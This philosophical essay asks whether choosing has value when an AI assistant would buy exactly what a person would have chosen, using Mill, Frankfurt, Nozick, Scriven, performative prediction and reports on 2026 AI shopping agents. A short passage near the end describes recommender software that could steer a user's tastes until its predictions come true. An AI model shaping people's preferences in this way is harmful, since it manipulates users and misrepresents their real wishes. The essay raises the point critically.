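# Does choosing add value when an AI would select exactly what you would have chosen?

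## An AI that selects exactly what you would have chosen

People mostly value choosing for what it gets them. A diner who orders from the menu will probably like the dinner better than one who eats whatever the kitchen sends out. Philosophers and economists have also asked whether choosing has value beyond its results, so that a person who chose a thing has something that a person who was given the same thing lacks. In ordinary life, people who don't choose for themselves usually end up with something different, which makes it hard to tell whether they miss choosing or the thing they would have chosen.

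A good enough predictor, meaning a system that forecasts which option a person would choose, would remove that difficulty. If it forecasts correctly and acts on the forecast, the person gets exactly what they would have picked, without having picked it. What, if anything, has the person lost?

### Four ways to get the same bowl

Ana needs an anniversary present for her husband. A shop near her office has twelve suitable gifts, including a blue bowl, a brass lamp and a chess set. Using years of her purchases and messages, the assistant on her phone correctly predicts that she would choose the blue bowl. Four things could happen next.

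- Predicted only: the assistant forecasts that Ana will take the bowl, and does nothing about it. Ana looks over the twelve, takes the bowl and pays.
- Substituted: the assistant buys the bowl without asking her.
- Proposed: the assistant offers the bowl and Ana confirms the purchase.
- Lucky match: a stranger who knows nothing about Ana buys the same bowl, and a mix-up at the shop sends the bowl to her house and the bill to her card.

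Each time, her husband unwraps the same blue bowl.

Prediction and substitution are easy to run together, because the same forecast figures in both. But a forecast on its own takes nothing from Ana. Her sister might have guessed the bowl too, and Ana's choice would have been no less Ana's for that. If she changes her mind at the till, she walks out with the lamp and the forecast turns out false. Substitution is a further step: the predictor's selection takes effect in place of the person's own choice. Ana never gets to the till. Some people dislike being predictable, and some dislike how much a phone company has to know about them to predict them, but those complaints apply just as well when the assistant keeps its forecast to itself. The puzzle about the value of choosing concerns substitution. (Whether a perfect forecast is even possible is a separate dispute, and the example simply grants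 it.)

Proposed is less clear-cut. Ana's act settles the matter, and she could have declined, but she has judged one object, whereas in Predicted only, she judged twelve. Proposed is similar to a personalised default, in which the software's selection stands unless the customer objects. In *Affording Choice*, a review of a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Doerfler imagines a world where Amazon selects the toilet paper and Netflix the films unless the customer overrides them. A default of this kind works much like a proposal if Ana reads her messages, but like a substitution in a busy week when she reads nothing.

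Ana might also tell the assistant to buy whatever she would have picked. She has then chosen who does the selecting, which fits the title of Sunstein's (2014) paper, *Choosing Not to Choose*. In Substituted, she gives no such instruction. Many people seem to want neither version. The paper found that most people preferred choosing actively to "predictive shopping", in which a seller supplies goods based on a forecast of what the customer wants.

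Versions of these arrangements are now on sale. Meta's shopping agent Muse can search for products and prepare purchases for the user to approve, according to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026). This is the Proposed arrangement. Muse can also place orders and pay if the user gives permission, according to *AI can now do your holiday shopping. Many Canadians say no thanks* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). OpenAI's Wallet, which appeared in November 2026, lets an agent pay within limits that the customer sets. Muse's ordering feature and Wallet are both close to the Substituted arrangement, except that the customer has to switch them on.

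They are also much worse at it than Ana's assistant. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the customer wanted or failed to ask relevant questions, such as whether the television had to work with games. A customer might refuse to use such an agent simply because they want the right television. Experiments are needed to show how close models of individual people now come to Ana's assistant.

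### Right this once, or right whatever Ana wanted

Two assistants could both buy the blue bowl Ana would have chosen today, yet differ greatly in how they selected it. Suppose one buys it simply because Ana has bought blue things before. That assistant would have bought the bowl even if she had tired of blue and wanted the brass lamp. The other tracks what Ana wants, so it would have bought the lamp in that case.

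| Who selects | Present if Ana favours the bowl | Present if Ana favours the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | bowl | lamp |
| Tracking assistant | bowl | lamp |
| Assistant with the blue rule | bowl | bowl |
| Stranger | bowl | bowl |

Let *p* be whichever of the twelve things Ana favours, and let *f*(*p*) be the thing that arrives. When Ana chooses for herself, or the tracking assistant chooses for her, *f*(*p*) = *p* for all twelve values of *p*. Under the blue rule, *f*(*p*) is the blue bowl for every *p*. The same is true when the stranger chooses, because he follows his own taste. The four functions agree only when *p* is the blue bowl, which is what Ana in fact favours.

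The obvious objection to the blue rule and the stranger is that Ana's preference made no difference, since she would have got the same thing whatever she wanted. This objection fails against the tracking assistant, because what arrives depends on her preference as fully as it would if she did the shopping. That makes the tracking assistant the hard case. Anyone who thinks that Ana loses control when it buys for her has to explain what control is, beyond *f*(*p*) = *p*.

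One candidate is that control requires an act. A thermostat responds to a room's temperature without the room doing anything, and the tracking assistant responds to Ana's preferences in much the same way. The bowl arrives because of what Ana is like, not because of anything she does. This is certainly a difference between the two cases, but we still need a reason to think it matters.

### What stays fixed and what varies

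The example holds the bowl, its price and the husband's pleasure constant. But he might well be less pleased to learn that a phone bought his present, in which case the result has changed and there is no puzzle. We can avoid this by supposing either that he never finds out or that he finds out and does not mind. The second supposition is cleaner, because a husband who doesn't know may ask Ana whether she picked the bowl herself, and in Substituted she would then have to disappoint him or lie.

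The cases differ in who makes the selection and in what Ana did. In Predicted only, she spent, say, forty minutes picking things up and putting them down. She may have discovered that she no longer likes brass, or remembered something her husband said in the spring about chess. In Substituted, she did none of this and has forty minutes to spend on something else.

The forty minutes count in favour of the assistant. According to Doerfler, Sunstein sees freeing up time as one advantage of letting software select, and for toilet paper it is a strong one. What Ana learned counts in favour of choosing for herself, because it may make next year's present better. Both effects come later than the bowl or in another part of her life, but someone who believes that only results matter can still include them in the total.

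To isolate the philosophical question, it helps to set these effects aside. Suppose Ana would have learned nothing in the shop and would have spent the saved time staring out of a train window. If she still has some reason to wish she had chosen the bowl herself, that reason cannot lie in the bowl or in any further effect of choosing it.

### Narrow and wide outcomes

A quick way to remove the problem is to deny that the results were ever the same. In Predicted only, Ana's husband has a bowl that Ana chose, and in Substituted he has a bowl that an assistant chose, so the two cases end in different states of the world.

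This reply uses "outcome" in a wide sense that includes the act of choosing and who chooses, as well as the thing that arrives. In the narrow sense, the outcome is only the end result, leaving out how it came about: a bowl, a smaller bank balance and a pleased husband. The economist Amartya Sen calls the narrow kind a "culmination outcome" and the wide kind a "comprehensive outcome".

Sen had good reason to want the wide kind. Economic theory often describes a person as ranking the available options and choosing one ranked highest. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, pointed out that a person's preferences may depend on how a choice is made, including who makes it. Ana is not confused if she would rather have a bowl she chose than an identical bowl somebody else chose. She can still rank her options, but their descriptions have to include who chose the bowl.

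However, merely assuming the wide sense does not answer the puzzle. It includes the act of choosing in the description of the outcome but leaves open whether the act has any value there. The description could equally include many other facts, such as that the purchase of the bowl in Substituted passed through a data centre, or that Ana carried the bowl in Predicted only past a bakery. Nobody thinks these facts matter to the value of the present. Answering the puzzle requires an argument for why Ana's choosing the bowl matters to that value when her carrying it past a bakery does not.

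Appealing to Ana's preferences isn't quite enough of an argument either. If she does prefer to choose, she may have good reason to, or she may have picked up a habit from a world in which other people's selections usually turned out worse than her own. A successful argument may well conclude that we should use the wide sense of "the same result", but it can't assume this from the start, so the phrase has to mean the same narrow outcome.

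### Three things a choice might be good for

The usual names for the kinds of value that choosing might have go back to *The Significance of Choice*, lectures that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave at Oxford in 1986. Instrumental value is the value of choice as a means to a result that one will like. Representative value is the value of having a result come from and express one's own taste, judgement, care or skill. Scanlon called it "demonstrative" value in 1986 and illustrated it with an anniversary present. Symbolic value is the value of having a choice because lacking it would mark one as less than competent. Scanlon did not think that the three were mutually exclusive or exhaustive.

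The tracking assistant affects these values differently. Instrumental value depends on how reliable the other ways of selecting are, and the assistant is as reliable as Ana, so choosing for herself makes her no more likely to get the right bowl. Representative value is harder to judge. The bowl suits Ana's taste perfectly whoever buys it, but suiting her taste may not be the same as coming from it. Symbolic value seems to depend on custom. If most people still buy their own anniversary presents and an assistant takes over buying Ana's, people might infer that she could not manage it herself. They would infer nothing about her if everyone's assistant did the same.

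Something like the first two values turns up when pollsters ask people why they will not use AI to buy gifts. The totals in these polls are hard to reconcile. Sataua cites a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping in 2026, while NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) gives a National Retail Federation figure of 59% of US shoppers who did plan to, over a single weekend. The reasons are more useful. Among the people in the Bank of America survey who did not plan to use AI, 26% said they did not trust its recommendations, an instrumental worry that a perfect predictor would remove. But 37% said that AI takes away the personal aspect of giving, and it is much less clear that better predictions would help them.

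Colleen Kirk, a marketing professor whom Sataua interviewed, thinks that shoppers gain a sense of ownership from the time and thought they put into choosing a gift, and that AI can take that sense away: "It's like the AI owns the process rather than me." A shopper in Toronto told Vennavally-Rao that it was better to think for oneself and come up with a genuine idea.

This evidence is only suggestive. None of these people had an assistant like Ana's, and someone who calls an AI's gift impersonal may be picturing something that would suit anybody. Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season’s Secret Santa?* (2026) reports that 65% of shoppers were willing to get ideas for presents from AI, whereas just 23% trusted it to pay. That gap could equally reflect a wish to have the final say or worry about credit card security.

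### When the AI would choose better

Most writing about AI and human choice concerns a different case, in which the AI chooses better than the person. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines an AI far more advanced than today's that offers people relief from the fatigue of deciding. They let it decide what to eat, whom to date and how to vote, and the paper warns that they would lose the capacity to set their own goals. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further and supposes that AI does practically everything better than people.

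According to *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Arena Magazine's review of the book, even the case for raising your own child is weaker there, because if an AI nanny would do it better, parents who insist on doing it themselves do the child some harm.

In such cases, choosing for yourself can mean accepting a worse result. Scanlon wanted to pick the furniture and pictures for his own apartment, although a decorator or an art expert might do it better. Someone in that position has to decide how much worse a room he will accept so that it is his own work. "Better" is also debatable, since the expert's standard may differ from that of the person who lives there.

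Ana's assistant raises neither problem. It buys whatever Ana would have bought, even if that is a mistake, and has no view of its own about what would make a good present. If her husband would secretly have liked the lamp more, the assistant still buys the bowl. Choosing for herself therefore doesn't make the present worse, and if we set aside the forty minutes, it has no disadvantage at all. Even a very small value in the act of choosing would then be enough reason for Ana to choose. The example can help us judge whether choosing has such a value, but not how large it is, or whether Ana should still choose for herself when the assistant knows that her husband would prefer the lamp.

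## Authorship and results without action, from Mill to Nozick (1859–1974)

In 1859 John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, gave three reasons why a person should not simply live by custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their customs may not suit him. And even if a custom is good and suits him, following it merely because it is the custom will not develop in him the qualities that distinguish a human being. The first two reasons concern ending up with the wrong thing, which an assistant that tracks Ana's taste prevents. The third is more interesting because it applies even when the result is fine.

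Mill thinks that perception, judgement, "discriminative feeling" and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice" and, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who plans his own life needs observation to see, judgement to foresee, discrimination to decide, and then firmness to stick to the decision, while someone who lets the world plan it for him needs only the ability to imitate. Mill admits that the imitator might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asks "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

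Mill imagined automatons in human form that could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try lawsuits, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thought it would be a considerable loss to replace even the men and women of his own day with them, though he considered those people starved specimens of what human nature could produce. For Mill, it mattered not only what people do but also "what manner of men they are" that do it.

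This image has less bearing on Ana than it may seem to. Mill imagines automatons replacing people, whereas in Substituted a machine takes over one errand and Ana keeps her taste and judgement. We can agree that it would be a loss to exchange people for automatons without thinking that a house is worse because a machine built it.

### What survives a single purchase

Mill conflates a claim about development with a claim about worth. The claim about development is that not choosing makes people bad at choosing. The claim about worth is that a person who lives by his own judgement is a better example of a human being than one whom others lead, even if the difference has no further effects.

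The development claim has little force against a single substituted choice. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* accepts this, though it uses Mill to argue against Sunstein's recent case for AI "Choice Engines", which would steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. The essay separates Mill's argument that people know their own circumstances best, which a well-informed AI undermines, from his argument that choosing forms the chooser. On the second argument, the damage comes from handing over every significant choice for a decade. Whether skills fade in this way is an empirical question. In Ana's case, we have already supposed that she would have learned nothing in the shop.

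The worth claim is a little stronger. But Mill says that a person exercises these qualities in proportion to how much of his conduct he determines for himself, and choosing one bowl is a very small part of Ana's conduct. It won't make her a different kind of person. At most, forty minutes of judging presents involves a little more of what Mill admired than forty minutes of looking out of a train window. That gives her a reason to use her judgement on something, but no particular reason to use it on a present, and she would do better by Mill's standard if she spent the time on a hard decision at work.

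A more promising line comes later in the chapter, where Mill writes that if a person has some common sense and experience, his own way of laying out his existence is the best, "because it is his own mode". This could mean that a way of life is better because it came from the person who lives it. But Mill immediately turns to coats and boots, which fit a man only if someone makes them to his measure or he has a warehouse full to choose from. That is an argument about fit, and "made to measure" is a fair description of what Ana's assistant provides.

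A variation on the example shows that something is still missing. Suppose the assistant buys the bowl at nine in the morning. At lunchtime Ana, who doesn't know this, stands at the shop window, weighs up all twelve gifts and settles on the bowl. Then she gets a message that it is on its way. She has exercised every faculty that Mill cares about. If it still seems wrong to call the purchase her doing, the reason must be the lack of a connection between her decision and the purchase.

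### The watcher who never steps in

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise.

Frankfurt starts with a man called Jones, who decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version, Jones panics, forgets his decision and obeys out of terror. Frankfurt holds him responsible for the decision but not for the action, because the decision played no part in causing the action. (Ana at the shop window is in much the same position.) In another version, Jones would have given in to the threat, but in fact he acts on the reasons he already had. Frankfurt thinks this Jones is fully responsible.

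An objector could insist that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. So Frankfurt changed the story.

1. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not show his hand.
2. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. He is an excellent judge of what Jones is going to decide.
3. If Jones is about to decide on anything else, Black will step in with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference with Jones's brain, and make sure that Jones decides on the right action and performs it.
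4. Jones, for reasons of his own, decides on exactly what Black wants and does it. Black does nothing.

Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Frankfurt argued that this is because, without Black, the same thing would have happened for the same reasons. A fact that plays no part in explaining why someone acted should carry no weight when we judge him for the act. Frankfurt therefore proposed the weaker principle that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise.

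Black could predict Jones's decision without supernatural powers. Frankfurt suggests that Jones's face might always have twitched before he decided one way, and never before he decided the other. Frankfurt adds that a suitably programmed machine could take Black's place.

The chapter *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out a common reply, the "flicker of freedom", which holds that Jones still has a slight alternative. Black's method depends on some early sign that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, and Jones could either give that sign or not. This may rescue the original principle, but it is hard to believe that being able to give such a sign makes the action Jones's own.

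Authorship of a present is a less serious matter than guilt, but we can apply Frankfurt's test to it by removing a factor and asking whether what happened, or why it happened, would have been different. In Predicted only, removing the forecast changes neither. Suppose that the assistant, like Black, was also ready to intervene, and would have blocked her card if she had tried to buy anything but the bowl. If she picks the bowl for her own reasons and the assistant never blocks the card, the present is still just as much her doing, so authorship doesn't require that she could have bought the lamp instead.

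In Substituted, a calculation on a model of Ana produces the purchase. Without the assistant, the bowl would still arrive, because Ana would go to the shop and buy it. Her own choosing is therefore a back-up, like Black in Frankfurt's story, that would have produced the result if something else hadn't. If an idle back-up takes nothing away from Jones's authorship, then an idle back-up can't make Ana an author either.

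In Proposed, Ana's confirmation is a real cause, but she ended up with the bowl and not the lamp in large part because the assistant offered her the bowl.

### Ana's taste as a cause

A defender of the assistant can fairly object that Ana had plenty to do with the result. Her taste shaped years of purchases and messages, these shaped the model, and the model selected the bowl. If authorship depends on what caused the result, Ana's character is one of the causes, as it would be if she had done the shopping, though by a different route.

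Frankfurt's twitch example helps show why this isn't enough. Suppose that Jones's face always twitches just before he decides to raise his hand. Black sees the twitch and pulls the hand up on a string before Jones can decide anything. The twitch came from Jones, accurately indicated what he was about to decide, and helped cause the hand to go up, but Jones still didn't raise his hand. Frankfurt notes that the phases leading up to a decision are not part of the decision, and Ana's old receipts are much further from a decision than a twitch is.

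We already treat human predictors this way. If Ana's sister has known her taste for thirty years and uses that knowledge to choose and buy the bowl, the sister is the buyer, even if Ana's taste completely explains the selection.

The defender might reply that when Ana shops for herself, her taste also works through machinery she doesn't observe, and ask why a route through her brain should count when a route through a data centre doesn't. A better answer than location is that the two routes use her taste differently. If surgeons replaced a damaged part of Ana's brain with a chip that did the same job, she would still be the one choosing. In the shop, she treats her husband's remark about chess as a reason, and she can ask herself whether it is a good one. The assistant treats her tendency to be moved by such remarks as evidence of what she will do. It is working out what Ana would buy, which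 is a different activity from deciding what to buy, even if both lead to the same bowl.

So the objection doesn't make Ana an author, though it does set Substituted apart from Lucky match.

Frankfurt's test also doesn't explain why Ana should want to be the author of a choice. It only identifies who the author is. We care who committed a crime or carried out a rescue because we blame and thank people for what they did. Perhaps a husband's thanks for a present work a little like that, but nobody expects thanks for choosing the toilet paper.

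### Nozick's three machines

Frankfurt mentions in a footnote that Robert Nozick had already used a similar example in lectures. Nozick (1974) later asked what people would lack if machines gave them everything except doing things themselves, and he described three such machines in *The Experience Machine*, a short passage from his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

In Nozick's famous experience machine, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it seems to you that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You select two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to select the next two years. While you are inside, you don't know that none of it is happening. Nozick gave three reasons for staying out. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, whereas someone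 in the tank is an "indeterminate blob". And the tank confines us to a reality that people have made.

Nozick then imagined further machines to supply what the tank lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into whatever sort of person you would like to be, so long as you remained yourself. He thought that surely nobody would use it to become as they wished and then climb into the tank. In case we also want to make a difference in the world, he added the result machine, which "produces in the world any result you would produce".

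This is Ana's puzzle in its first form, and also in a more general one. The result machine produces a real novel with your sentences in it. Nozick adds that the machine "injects your vector input into any joint activity", which presumably means that it pushes as hard as you would have, in the same direction. If Ana and her sisters were voting on a present for their mother, it would cast Ana's vote, and the tally would be the same as if she had voted herself. The machine doesn't improve on what you would have done, so if you would have burnt the dinner, it burns the dinner too.

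Nozick described the result machine in a single sentence and didn't explain how it would discover what you would produce. Ana's assistant does this for choices by forecasting them. The two also differ in scale. The assistant makes one purchase, but a result machine could take over everything you do, which makes it hard to say what "you would produce" means. Suppose it writes your first three novels. The third novel you would have written depends on what you would have learned from writing the first two, but you wrote neither. By then the machine is producing the work of someone with ten years of practice that you don't have. Mill's point about development is a strong objection here, but not to the assistant's choice of the blue bowl, because skipping one shopping trip leaves Ana the same person she would have been if she had chosen the bowl herself.

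You could also use the other two machines, the transformation machine to gain the ten years' worth of skill and the experience machine to gain the feeling of having written. You would then be the kind of person who writes such novels, you would seem to remember writing them, and they would be in the bookshops, but you would not have written them.

Nozick found the machines most disturbing for "their living of our lives for us". He suggested that it may be misguided to keep searching for some further function that machines can't perform. Perhaps we desire "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality", which no machine can do for us.

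The claim that no machine can live your life for you is memorable, but it is a weak argument. It is true in the sense that no machine can sneeze for you, and nobody would mind missing a sneeze. If only you can perform an activity, you lose it when a machine produces the result instead, but it doesn't follow that the activity was worth having.

Nozick said he believed the matter was connected with free will and with causal accounts of knowledge, but he didn't elaborate. On a causal account, a true belief counts as knowledge only if the fact helped to cause it in the right way, which is why a lucky guess isn't knowledge. By analogy, a result that matches your will might count as your doing only if your will helped to cause it. This rules out Lucky match, but much less clearly the tracking assistant. To rule out the assistant, we would have to add that "the right way" must include a decision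 by Ana, and the importance of such a decision is what is in dispute.

In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick was more direct about choice. He wrote that part of what we want to be real is "our actually (and freely) choosing, not merely the appearance of that". He also held that people want contact with reality because it matters, and that its importance doesn't come only from their wanting it.

### Attachment to how things are now

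Nozick relied on his readers' reluctance to plug in, but that reluctance may come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever arrangement one already has. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 testing for this bias by asking people whether they would leave a machine to which they were already connected.

Felipe De Brigard later tested a version of Nozick's experience machine on undergraduates. They imagined a man at the door telling them that their whole life so far had been a computer program and offering to unplug them. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% wanted to return to reality when they knew nothing about their life there. Only 13% did when they would be in a maximum-security prison, and 50% did when they would be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025),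 De Brigard still offers status quo bias and risk aversion as alternatives to Nozick's explanation.

These groups had only 24 students each, and the design reverses the bias instead of removing it, because the machine is now the familiar option. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove the bias. When he gave students Nozick's original case, 66 of 79 preferred reality. He then asked other students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and whose best experiences had nearly all come from the machine. About 55% recommended the machine, a rise of some 40 percentage points. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributed only about 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to deciding for a stranger, and 16 to reducing other irrelevant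 factors.

Boris's machine also offered him a much more enjoyable life, so people could recommend it while still thinking reality counts for something. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally happy. Of 81 participants, 73 said that Boris should choose the real one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result is badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the lives were equally good. The objection is fair but perhaps not fatal, since Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

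Much of the apparent preference for real life over an experience machine may be attachment to other people. In Weijers's later experiments, 42% of 140 participants thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. The figure was 68% in a different group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

For Ana's purposes, all these experiments share a limitation. In the machine, neither Boris's achievements nor his decisions are real, so a preference for the real life could be a preference for real achievements or for real decisions. An accidental difference in wording between two versions comes closest to separating them. In 2011 Weijers told participants that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124, or 60%, recommended it to Boris. The later version said that people only *felt* as if they made autonomous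 decisions, and 55% recommended it. We might expect a larger drop if people cared a great deal about really choosing, but the two versions went to different students in different years, and a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance.

The result machine properly separates results from doing, since its results are real and only the doing is missing. Reactions to it could still reflect habit, because we are used to doing things for ourselves. Reversing the case again would test for this. Suppose an assistant has bought every present Ana has given since childhood, always the one she would have picked, and she can now switch it off and go to the shops. If she would happily leave it on, her reluctance to switch it on in the original case is poor evidence that choosing has value. But if she looked back on those presents and felt that they had never quite come from her,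 habit couldn't explain the feeling, because she was used to letting the assistant buy them.

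## Whether there is an answer to predict before a person decides (since 1958)

In Substituted, Ana never chooses, so the assistant forecasts a decision that nobody makes. The example assumes that the forecast can still be correct because "Ana would have chosen the blue bowl" is true before she has thought about it. If nothing makes that sentence true, the forecast can't be correct, and we can't ask what Ana loses when the result is the same.

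### Deciding is not forecasting

Ana herself, standing in the shop, doesn't feel that there is an answer to look up. *Decision, Intention and Certainty* (Hampshire and Hart, 1958) examines what changes when someone goes from "I think I will do it, but I am not sure" to "I know now what I will do". Usually the person has made up their mind rather than found more evidence about themselves. According to the summary in *Intentionality in Herbert Harts legal philosophy* (Ogleznev, 2011), a person's certainty about their own voluntary actions is necessarily connected with deciding and doesn't rest on evidence. A list of Ana's past purchases might convince her that she is the sort of person who buys bowls, but she would still have to decide whether to buy this one.

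The philosopher Richard Moran later drew a similar contrast between observing one's own mind and making up one's mind. Ana can study her habits as she might study her sister's, and learn what she tends to want. If she only did that, she would never decide what to buy and would have to wait to see what she bought.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons for each. You might predict that you will lose a match because your opponent is better, or decide to lose it to save your strength. Either way, you expect to lose. Your opponent's skill is evidence about whether you *will* lose, a question anyone could ask about anyone, while saving your strength is a reason *to* lose, and only you can settle whether to do that. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime.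 Even if you believe them completely, you won't go for a walk intentionally until you decide to, and you will decide because something about walking seems good.

This explains why Ana can't replace her decision with a forecast, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing for the assistant to forecast.

### Announcing the forecast

A more serious difficulty is that a forecast can change the choice it predicts. Suppose only the bowl and the lamp are left in the shop, and Ana hates being predictable. Whichever one the assistant announces she will take, she takes the other. A steadier person would ignore the announcement, and a suggestible one would follow it.

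| Ana's temperament | Takes, on hearing "bowl" | Takes, on hearing "lamp" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | lamp | bowl | neither |
| Steady, favours the bowl | bowl | bowl | "bowl" |
| Suggestible | bowl | lamp | both |

The philosopher Michael Scriven called people like the contrary Ana "contrapredictive". In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) specified that proving the predictor wrong must be worth more to such a person than the difference in value between her best and worst options. If the bowl is worth 10 to Ana and the lamp 7, proving the assistant wrong must be worth more than 3 to her.

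The assistant could keep its forecast secret, and Scriven agreed that determinism does not imply that a forecast will still hold once it is announced. But he also made the bolder claim that even a secret forecast can fail.

1. Ana knows everything that the assistant knows about her, and has time to work out what follows from it.
2. Suppose this information implies that she will take the bowl.
3. Ana works this out, realises that the assistant must be predicting the bowl, and takes the lamp.
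4. The information therefore implied something false, so some of it was false.

Scriven concluded that accurate information about such a person implies no prediction at all. He counted a secret prediction as a prediction, but not one that is impossible to make.

Scriven used an experiment on himself to answer the objection that Ana would have to do what the assistant predicted if it knew everything about her. Someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so Scriven has almost certainly defied at least one prediction the psychologist would have made. He admits that this is a fairly trivial feat. It is good evidence that people can defy a forecast they have heard, but it doesn't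 show that they can always work out what an unheard forecast would be.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson dispute this step. They accept that Ana can defy a prediction that is announced to her. But to predict her in secret, the assistant has to work out how her calculation will end, and her calculation is an attempt to copy the assistant's. The more calculating she can do, the more the assistant has to do, and vice versa. Scriven's argument requires both of them to finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that they can. If only the assistant finishes, Ana never learns the forecast and it comes true. If the assistant can't finish, it has to guess. So for any assistant there could be an Ana it can't predict, and for any Ana there could be an assistant that predicts her. Scriven wanted to show that there could be an Ana whom no possible assistant could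 predict, but she would need to be able to calculate for ever.

This reply can be disputed in exotic cases, but it is hard to reject for shopping. Ana has forty minutes and can't redo a data centre's calculation in her head. Her best defence against being predicted is to decide by tossing a coin, and her choice is then exactly as hard to predict as the toss.

### Forecasts that survive publication

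Some public forecasts come true even though people react to them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would upset the events they described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on elections from the same year, showed that a public forecast can account for people's reactions and still be correct. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction*, a correct public forecast exists whenever the result responds to the forecast continuously, meaning without sudden jumps.

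Suppose a candidate would get 72% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast lower her result by 2 points, because some supporters relax and stay at home. If a pollster publishes 72%, she gets 57.6%. If the pollster publishes 50%, she gets 62%. But if the pollster publishes 60%, she loses 12 points and gets 60%. A forecast of *p* per cent leads to a result of *R*(*p*) = 72 − 0.2*p*, and 60 is the "fixed point", where *R*(*p*) = *p*.

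The general argument doesn't depend on a particular formula. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. If the result never jumps as we raise the forecast from 0% to 100%, the forecast and the result must be equal at some point.

Scriven objected that a real electorate's response to a forecast may well jump rather than change gradually. If the candidate gets 55% whenever the forecast gives her half the vote or less, and 45% whenever it gives her more, no forecast comes true. This could happen if some of her supporters want her to do well but not to win. The contrary Ana is always in this position, because she has no option between the bowl and the lamp.

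The assistant could announce a probability instead. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always find forecasts that match results on average, even when people's reactions to a forecast change abruptly. The paper also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in what happens. For example, the assistant could put the chance that Ana takes the bowl just under 50% on half of her shopping trips and just over 50% on the rest. If she always picks the option it rates less likely, she takes the bowl half the time, so the forecasts are right on average. But a forecast of about 50% doesn't help an assistant that has to buy one option or the other.

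The perfect predictor therefore needs some secrecy. The steady Ana can hear the forecast without making it false, but the contrary Ana must not hear it or work it out until it is too late to act on it. Her sister can know it if she doesn't tell Ana. Substituted meets this condition easily because the assistant buys the bowl and tells Ana afterwards. Proposed is riskier because offering Ana the bowl comes close to telling her that she will want it.

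If Ana is suggestible, the assistant looks right whatever it announces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning what people will do from steering them towards what the model predicts, and both make a platform's predictions more accurate. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of a Netflix viewer who only moderately enjoys a recommended film. The software could revise its estimate of the viewer's taste, or keep recommending similar films until the viewer comes to like them. An assistant that had never been wrong about Ana might have achieved this by changing her. It should forecast the choice she would make if she had heard nothing from it.

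### Being predicted and still deciding

Suppose there is a fact about what Ana will do, and someone knows it. Some philosophers have thought that if Ana knew it too, she could no longer sensibly decide. Hieronymi disagrees. In her best example, a friend who knows you well is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend, so you are sure too. But you don't yet see the reasons the way your friend expects you to, and you haven't decided. As you work through the reasons and find them convincing, you don't need to forget what your friend told you. If anything, you become more impressed by how well your friend knows you.

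People may think otherwise because they confuse what is certain with what is out of their control. Hieronymi mentions a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever the patient does, so the patient has nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. In the adoption case, you are certain the adoption will happen, but it will happen only because you decide on it. This seems to fully answer the worry that a correct forecast makes Ana's decision a formality. A determinist can hold that her choice of the bowl was settled long ago and that her deliberating was part of how it was settled.

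A 2024 forum post, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, defends a similar view for an AI far more capable than any human. It compares a person to a program whose source code someone has erased after translating it into machine code. What the machine does still depends on what the source code meant. Similarly, the post argues, an AI could become better than you at working out what you will decide, but you would still be the reason for the decision. If the AI showed you a formal proof that you were about to take the bowl, you could ignore it and take the lamp, which would mean the proof had never been correct.

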